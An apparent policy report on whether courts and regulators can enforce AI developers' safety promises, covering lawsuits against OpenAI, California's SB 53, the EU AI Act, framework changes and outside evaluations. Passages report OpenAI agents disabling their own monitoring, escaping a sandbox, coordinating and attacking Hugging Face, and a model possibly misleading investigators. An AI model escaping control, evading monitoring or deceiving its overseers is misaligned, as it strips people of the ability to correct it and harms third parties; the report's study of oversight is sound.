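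OpenAI has replied publicly that every major lab has the same problem. This doesn't answer the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI said about its own testing. It is a better argument against the nuisance claim, where a judge may consider whether safer methods exist. OpenAI also told the Associated Press that it had strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on either claim.

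Much of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI, including the figure of 80 incidents and an October report that agents inside the company could disable their own monitoring. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that the company had promised in September to disclose such incidents even when it wasn't sure they were significant. OpenAI's lawyers may now advise it to disclose less. A court could reduce that risk by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for lower penalties.

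Other states are asking courts for stronger restrictions. Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI in June under the state's law against deceptive practices, and in September asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that this request was still pending in November. Eight more states sued in October over harm to ChatGPT's users. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless the company can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values.

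If these states win, a judge or a court-appointed overseer could decide which models OpenAI may build. That would also be central control, but a judge has to hear both sides and give reasons. The Commerce Department did neither publicly before it restricted Anthropic's models in June.

### Campaigners with no contract and no shares

On 12 November, four days before Bonta sued, the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund made a broader request to the same court. The four nonprofits asked it to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models until safety measures catch up. They also rely on the Unfair Competition Law.

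Unlike the attorney general, a private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property because of the conduct at issue. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time fighting an insurer's policy, so the nonprofits have a reasonable chance of having their case heard. Winning will be harder, because they want one judge to order much of an industry to halt. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under this law, so such an order is most of what they could gain.

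The nonprofits are using the companies' own warnings against them. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* notes that the nonprofits cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI turns out disastrously. A warning can help show that a company knew about a danger, even though it isn't a promise.

An earlier private lawsuit, focused on Hawaii, tried to hold OpenAI to things it had published. *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, in Scientific American, explains that the plaintiff wanted the company to restore a commitment to spend 20% of its resources on safety research and to follow its essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. A court could check the 20% if someone first settled which resources counted. The essay would be much harder to enforce because it mostly describes what OpenAI hoped and expected to do.

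### Shareholders

Shareholders can sue over how a PBC's directors balance profit with other interests only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a large listed company, $2 million worth. OpenAI was worth $852 billion when the Musk trial ended, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so a 2% stake would have cost about $17 billion. If OpenAI went public at the same value, the required stake would fall to $2 million, which a modest pension fund or a group of wealthy critics could afford. Anthropic's shareholders have had the $2 million threshold since the company listed in November 2026.

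A shareholder would find it easier to get into court than to win, because the law gives informed and disinterested directors wide discretion. Suppose Anthropic's directors limited a new model to 200 companies after reading a report on its hacking abilities. A shareholder might prove that 2,000 companies could have used it safely and still lose, because a cautious director could reasonably have chosen 200. The shareholder would have a stronger case if the directors had read no report, or if one of them owned a business that benefited from the shorter list. Even then, the court would likely only order the directors to reconsider, and they could make the same decision again and document it better.

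OpenAI's shareholders face an extra obstacle because the PBC's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Investors therefore can't challenge a safety restriction on the grounds that it cost them money. They could argue that the restriction wasn't really about safety, for example if OpenAI withheld a model to protect sales of a more expensive one. Whether shareholders have a case could thus depend on how the directors label a decision.

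Securities law gives investors in a listed company another way to sue. People who buy newly issued shares can sue over a materially false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. People who buy later generally have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. Suppose a developer told investors that it alone decided who could use its models, when it had already agreed to let officials approve each customer. If its shares fell when the truth came out, investors could have a strong claim.

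But investors would get money for the fall in the share price, and customers would still be without the model. A company can also protect itself by warning investors that it may restrict access at any time, for any reason. Securities law does more to make companies disclose how weak their promises are than to make them keep them. The warning is still useful to customers, who can read it too.

### Subscribers and the slowdown

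On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, and asked to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They say the companies agreed to slow down AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Antitrust law lets customers sue over illegal agreements between competitors, and those who win can receive three times their losses.

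According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on 12 September. Amodei published his essay about pacing the frontier that day, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis responded in agreement. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement between the companies, not just a shared opinion, and there was no agreement if each company would have slowed down regardless of what the others did. Altman's reply, quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026), could help either side. He said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption "to begin the work", which shows he was willing to act without one, but the work he meant was giving people confidence in safety. The plaintiffs also have to show that subscribers lost something, even though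 the companies were still releasing new models.

If there was an agreement, safety may be a poor defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the court held that antitrust law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. The AI companies can answer that common safety standards are different from a ban on price competition and can make a product better. An agreement to limit how quickly models improve would be harder to defend in that way.

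The plaintiffs are challenging a private deal. They don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argue in their work on the unilateralist's curse that one developer's restraint achieves little if others go ahead, and that a joint decision is safer. But antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to agree to withhold their models, though each company is generally free to withhold its own. A company that wants to slow down lawfully therefore has to act alone, which will have the least effect, or get a government to make the rule.

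### Which promises could a court enforce?

A promise to empower everyone is too vague for a court to enforce. A judge would have to decide how capable the AI must be, how much it may cost and what people must be free to do with it, and OpenAI has specified none of these. OpenAI's actual commitments are weaker than such a promise. In his April principles, Altman offers users as much freedom as OpenAI "reasonably can", with an exception for harm. In the essay that the Los Angeles Times quotes, Altman and Pachocki write that they "believe the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". This is a statement of opinion, so it would be a lie only if they didn't believe it.

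Other promises are specific enough for a judge to check, but each is useful only to people with the right to sue over it.

| Promise or statement | Could a court enforce it? | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will give users as much freedom as it "reasonably can" | Almost certainly not, because it is too vague | Probably nobody |
| OpenAI will explain changes to its principles | Probably not, although a court could check it, because it is only in a blog post | A state, if the promise was deceptive |
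| OpenAI tests its models under strict controls | Yes, if it was false when OpenAI said it | A state, or customers who lost money because of it |
| The Foundation will give 21 days' notice before agreeing to move a headquarters out of California | Yes, because it is in a signed agreement | California's attorney general |
| A developer will supply a named model for two years | Yes, if it is in a contract | The customer |

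Someone who lost access to a model would therefore need more than OpenAI's principles. A person using the free version has paid nothing, and terms of service usually let a company change or withdraw its products. A subscriber might get a refund for the unused part of the month. A business with its own contract could claim more if it guaranteed a particular model or a notice period, but large customers can negotiate such terms much more easily than a small clinic can.

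The clinic might have a claim without a contract if it had relied on a clear promise. Suppose OpenAI wrote to the clinic that a model would remain available until the end of 2027, and the clinic spent $200,000 building its appointment system around that model. If OpenAI withdrew the model before then, a court might order the company to compensate the clinic for some of that money. The court would be less likely to order OpenAI to restore the model, particularly if the company said it was dangerous.

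A few people could sue even if the developer had promised them nothing. California's civil rights law forbids businesses to discriminate by citizenship or immigration status, so a developer that chose to exclude foreign nationals living in the state could face claims from them. But the law allows discrimination based on immigration status when federal law requires it. The developer could therefore cite an order like the one Anthropic received in June as a defense, and the people it had excluded would have to challenge the government instead.

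## Can regulation turn a company's promises into legal duties?

A legislature can hold a developer to promises that its customers couldn't enforce. California has done this for promises about catastrophic risk, and New York and the European Union have passed comparable laws. But these laws mostly enforce caution. A developer may have to pay a penalty for ignoring its own safety rules, but it doesn't break these laws by refusing a model to someone who would have used it safely.

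### How California's law works

The heaviest duties in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The law works like this:

1. The developer publishes a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. They include how it sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally.
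2. It must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.
3. When it releases a new frontier model, it publishes a summary of the catastrophic risks it assessed, what it found and how far outside evaluators took part.
4. It reports any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
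5. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Nobody else can sue for these penalties.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

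The law doesn't set a maximum level of risk, and developers don't need anyone's approval to adopt a framework or change it. A developer could apparently weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model under the weaker rules on 10 March and explain the change on 30 March.

The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations may also be out of date. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models below it. The law's duties may therefore not apply to those models, however capable they are. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027.

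### Who would notice a violation?

No official routinely tests models or checks that developers follow their frameworks. A large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply with the rule on them by truthfully reporting that it used none.

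Employees are therefore important to enforcement. Under SB 53, developers may not punish staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents for reporting a violation, or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. The protection doesn't cover disclosures to journalists. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed contractors from the protection and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

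Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. This could help with the problem at OpenAI, where it is unclear whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the escaping agents. But quarterly reports could arrive too late. If somebody had filed one when the agents began exchanging messages on 12 May, the directors might not have seen it until August, after the attack on Hugging Face. The reporting channel also doesn't help when staff misjudge a warning, as OpenAI's did, because they don't realize there is anything to report.

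The attack also exposed a gap in the duty to report incidents. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI didn't have to tell the state, because the law covers incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm and excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. But the statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, even when nobody is hurt. The exclusion applies only to evaluations designed to bring out that deception, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. The state could argue that the exclusion didn't apply, but it would have to prove both the deception and the increased risk.

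Officials have turned to older laws instead. State attorneys general warned OpenAI in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, sent on 4 August 2026, that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy statutes. California's lawsuit in November also relied on older laws, according to press reports.

### A reason to promise less

If a company is penalized for breaking its own rules, it has a reason to write rules so loose that it can't break them. For example, a developer that promises 30 days of outside testing before every release breaks its framework if it releases a model after 28 days, while a developer that promises only to "consider" outside testing can comply without doing any.

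The fine is small for OpenAI, but a lawsuit would also expose internal documents and let critics say the company broke a safety law. Its lawyers would therefore still prefer to write "may" instead of "will".

Soon after SB 53 took effect, a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex showed how a company can benefit from unclear wording. OpenAI released this coding model in February 2026 and rated it "High" for cybersecurity risk, its first model to reach that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI's own rules required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

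OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model with High cyber abilities could also act independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it was relying on proxies and its own experts' judgment.

The disputed passage is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that lists dangers in one column and safeguards in another. The danger column mentions High cyber abilities "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. The Midas Project's reading is therefore closer to the text of the requirement, although OpenAI can reasonably argue that the safeguard is meant for the danger listed beside it. The requirement applies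 to large-scale use inside OpenAI, so the release alone wouldn't prove a violation.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there was no public sign of action on the complaint by December. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its own framework. A court could therefore have settled what OpenAI's words required, but without a case, OpenAI's interpretation stands.

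### OpenAI's two frameworks

Three months after that dispute, OpenAI made its new Frontier Governance Framework its binding framework under SB 53. The new framework commits OpenAI to less than the Preparedness Framework does on three important points.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping development | At the "Critical" level, "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No express duty to halt; OpenAI may approve "continued development" if the remaining risk is acceptable |
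| Third-party testing | If OpenAI decides a release needs deeper testing, it "will work with third-parties" when "available and feasible" | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" |
| Internal use | Requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of models rated High for cybersecurity | Covers internal use "in some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight |

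The two documents differ most clearly on stopping development, because they describe the most dangerous level of hacking ability in almost the same words. A model that can by itself find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems is "Critical" in one and "Tier 3" in the other. Only the older document tells OpenAI to stop developing such a model.

The newer framework is stricter in some ways. It covers harms starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a threshold taken from California law, while the Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the newer framework covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it among the risks that developers must assess.

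Some of the firmer promises apply only in Europe. OpenAI promises to write and carry out a plan to correct any failure to follow the EU code, and to update its risk report on a model if the case for the model's safety is seriously weakened. It makes no matching promises for California. So a company may promise more when a regulator specifies the content of its promises than when it can choose the content itself.

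This doesn't prove that SB 53 caused the weaker wording. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticized the 2025 version, saying it "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it didn't say how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. KQED cites an index by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause at certain red lines. Competition could explain that without any law.

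SB 53 also partly covers the stricter promise in the Preparedness Framework. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements, in any document, about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The attorney general could sue if OpenAI kept advertising its promise to halt after secretly deciding to ignore it, but would have a much weaker case if OpenAI broke the promise after an honest change of mind.

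The promise to halt faced its first real test that summer. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's unreleased model Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had committed to pausing at that level. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that new monitoring of OpenAI's models added about 20% to the company's computing needs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and set out safeguards for it. OpenAI launched Astra soon afterwards.

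OpenAI therefore made real sacrifices when its legally binding framework did not expressly require it to halt. But the promise left OpenAI to decide when the halt could end, because the company writes the safeguards and judges whether they are good enough. OpenAI had also expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model became Critical, but in August it was still rewriting the document.

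### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a serious incident. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

The EU gives its regulator far more power. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models since August 2025. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so the EU rules probably cover many of the Claude models that California's law may miss.

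| Law | Who can demand information? | Who can order changes? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services receives set reports; the attorney general can investigate | Nobody, under SB 53 itself | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | The new office and the attorney general | Mainly the courts, if the attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
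| EU AI Act | The European Commission, which can also test a model | The Commission, which can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission could enforce these rules only from 2 August 2026. By December, it had been able to do so for four months, a short time for a complex investigation. It is unclear whether it had used its strongest powers against a frontier developer by then.

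If the EU ordered a developer to withdraw a model, a public authority would be exercising central control over access. But the Commission would normally have to give the developer reasons and a chance to respond, and the developer could challenge the order in the EU's courts. By contrast, Anthropic got only a letter without details when the US government restricted its models in June. Even in the EU, the model's users would not have the same right to a hearing as the developer.

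### Federal bills and state laws

The United States had no comparable federal law in 2026, and the June executive order on frontier models was voluntary. That same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan produced a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, reports that other lawmakers were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill by August. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December.

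Attempts to override state AI laws have gone on for longer. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on them. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so he would need Congress or a judge to agree.

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If such a contract required secrecy about a model's risks, the developer might be able to withhold information that California would otherwise make it publish. California can also accept a federal system for reporting incidents if that system is at least about as strict. SB 53 stops the state's cities and counties from making rules about catastrophic risk, so San Francisco can't impose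 stricter ones on the companies based there.

### Does any of this protect access?

SB 53 gives users very little. When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" and provide a way for people to contact it. A clinic that OpenAI turned away could read the general restrictions and send a complaint, but the law wouldn't require OpenAI to reply or explain the exclusion.

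The law mostly doesn't cover the risks of central control either. A company that used a private model to gain lasting political influence by legal means wouldn't create a "catastrophic risk" as SB 53 defines it, and the definition expressly excludes lawful activity by the federal government. If an employee found that a "safety" restriction was really meant to protect sales of a more expensive model, the special whistleblower protection usually wouldn't apply, though California's general whistleblower law might.

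The EU does slightly more for businesses that build on someone else's model. The model's developer must give them technical documentation, and they can complain to the Commission if they think the developer has broken the rules. But they have no right to be supplied with the model.

CalCompute, a public computing cluster that SB 53 proposes, is a partial exception. The law provides for a 14-member consortium to design it, with seats for universities, labour organisations, public interest groups and technical experts. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027 and must recommend how to run the cluster, what it would cost and how to choose the users and projects it supports. *Coalition Research*, by a group following the project, lists the group's work on these questions as still in progress.

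CalCompute would mainly advance democratisation of development, because it would help researchers who can't afford large amounts of computing power. The consortium's membership adds some democratisation of governance. But the cluster wouldn't give anyone access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models. A university without access to them could use CalCompute to run an open-weight model, which might be several months behind. The state would also have to ration use of the machines, which would give it central control over a scarce resource, though it could publish its criteria.

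The consortium may start work only after the legislature funds it, and it must dissolve when it delivers its report. A developer's duty to publish a safety framework does not depend on that funding.

### What OpenAI wants from regulation

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, an earlier and tougher California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A year later, the company's head of global affairs asked Newsom to let federal or international safety frameworks count towards compliance with state law (Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). That would have spared OpenAI some duplicated work, but it could also have left California dependent on standards that others wrote.

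In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed building a national framework on the state laws and making CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. The following month Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called this "reverse federalism" and counted Illinois among the states, alongside California and New York. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI went further after the Hugging Face attack and asked California to add rules to SB 53.

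SB 53 offers little support for critics of such requests, who suspect that big companies want rules that will keep out smaller rivals. A startup below the law's $500 million revenue threshold avoids most of its duties. Among companies above the threshold, the smaller ones would bear a heavier burden. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company just over the threshold and 0.01% for one with revenue of $50 billion. In 2025 the bill's opponents were privately complaining about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

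The charge would be stronger against a federal system that required approval before release, because a large company could withstand the delay and would already know the officials. A national law could also help OpenAI by replacing several state laws with one weak standard. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes a more demanding proposal, which would require every frontier developer to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Anthropic would have to pay for an evaluator too, though it could afford one more easily than a smaller competitor could.

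OpenAI could make its strictest promise, to halt development at the Critical level, enforceable under existing law. If it copied the promise into its Frontier Governance Framework, SB 53 would require OpenAI to keep the promise for as long as the framework included it.

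## What can outside evaluators find out?

Outsiders can check some of an AI company's promises by reading what it publishes. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as outside testing, security and public reporting. Nine more had signed by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept their commitments.

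They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each copied word for word from the text. One indicator was whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple, the last to sign, came bottom with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

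A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, which doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish proof. A company with excellent security could score zero because it doesn't publish details, and it might have good reason not to, since a detailed description of its defences could help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

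A good score can mislead too. Companies that make no images or audio got full marks for labelling AI-generated media. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with the child-safety group Thorn, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The study is therefore a baseline for how well companies documented their promises at the end of 2024, but it doesn't measure empowerment, because none of its 30 indicators covers who gets to use a model.

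Newer scorecards rank the companies differently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest grade overall and in five of six areas, and OpenAI the highest in risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral received failing grades. The index grades safety practices in general, so OpenAI's loss of first place doesn't mean it now keeps fewer of its 2023 promises. Mistral came last even though it publishes many of its models' weights, so a safety grade doesn't reliably indicate how widely a company shares its AI.

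Some scorecards also give zeros for vague answers. Stanford CRFM's December 2025 *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI no points on how it acquires training data, although OpenAI had said that it used public information, material from partners, and text from users and human trainers.

### Testing a finished model

Evaluators who can use a model can test its abilities themselves instead of relying on the developer's claims. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw written reasoning. It also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. METR used its own set of software tasks. Its standard policy is to take no payment for such assessments.

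OpenAI had more power over what METR could publish. METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. In November 2025, OpenAI had said that it reviewed outside assessments for confidentiality and accuracy. That is reasonable, but a right to approve the whole post could also let a company delay an embarrassing finding that is accurate and reveals no secrets. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this to METR.

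Governments also test finished models. The AI Security Institute, part of the UK government, ran simulated cyberattacks with GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Taxpayers fund the institute, so it doesn't need money from developers, but it does rely on them for access to models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* calls the company's agreements with the institute and its American counterpart "voluntary".

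OpenAI also has a say in the test conditions. In a statement about outside cyber tests, OpenAI promised to review how it handles requests to give a model internet access or lower its safeguards, and how testers should report incidents. Some rules are necessary, because a model that can hack might escape from an evaluator's computers as easily as from its developer's. But the conditions affect what officials can learn. Testing with the safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer could do, while testing with them off shows what someone could do after bypassing them or stealing the weights. Officials deciding whether to restrict a model would need both results.

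Public funding doesn't guarantee publication either. In June, US officials reportedly told the American institute, CAISI, to pause its public reports on models.

### Reading internal records

The evidence of what happened in the Hugging Face attack was in OpenAI's internal records, so nobody could have worked it out by testing a finished model. METR proposed that independent researchers investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted them to find out whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

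On 29 July 2026 OpenAI agreed to a much smaller one. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms:

- The investigators took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.
- They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of its test had contributed to the misbehaviour.
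- They had two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI later invited them back twice, which made six days in all.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, except for a general description of its scope and terms.

The extra visits gave the investigators much more evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records of individual agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI ran a broader search and gave them 1,196 records, some of which they already had. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't search the company's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using.

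The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and the investigators couldn't rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. Another developer's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might not have wanted a rival's system to read its records.

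Evaluators who refuse a fee still aren't fully independent if they need the company to invite them back. Wijk and colleagues write that they worried their work might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry affected their judgment in drafting and editing the report. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those they note.

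The outside evaluators' report gives a detailed account of what the agents did and why. It doesn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the company's own investigation was any good, because the agreement excluded all three. The period they examined began on 26 June, so it left out the warning signs in May.

In a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September, US Senator Richard Blumenthal said he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures (Blumenthal 2026). The exclusions support his complaint, although OpenAI provided more time and data than it had first agreed to.

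### The pledge of employee-level access

Three days later, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to its systems. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO's call to pace AI development* (2026) reports that Altman replied that "employee-like access" was a great idea and that OpenAI would "do the same". Both men were under public pressure. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) describes the reaction to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

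OpenAI has so far carried out only part of the pledge. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months.
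- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. It has six weeks, starting in early December.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

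Employees normally have much more freedom than these evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, saying that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation with any employee it hasn't approved in advance. They also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently.

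OpenAI told NPR, which produced the report, that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees. These are fair points about a first attempt, and a company has good reason to protect its models and trade secrets. But they are a weaker defence because Altman had promised more than a limited trial.

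Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI thought the company was backing away from the pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, and he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". The three aren't neutral, because they are in dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support their view on access. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the stated reason for the dismissals was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

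Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the first task on Amodei's list. The four agreements may be better evidence that OpenAI is keeping its commitment to independent assessments under its AI accord with the White House. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company saying that the agreements support that commitment.

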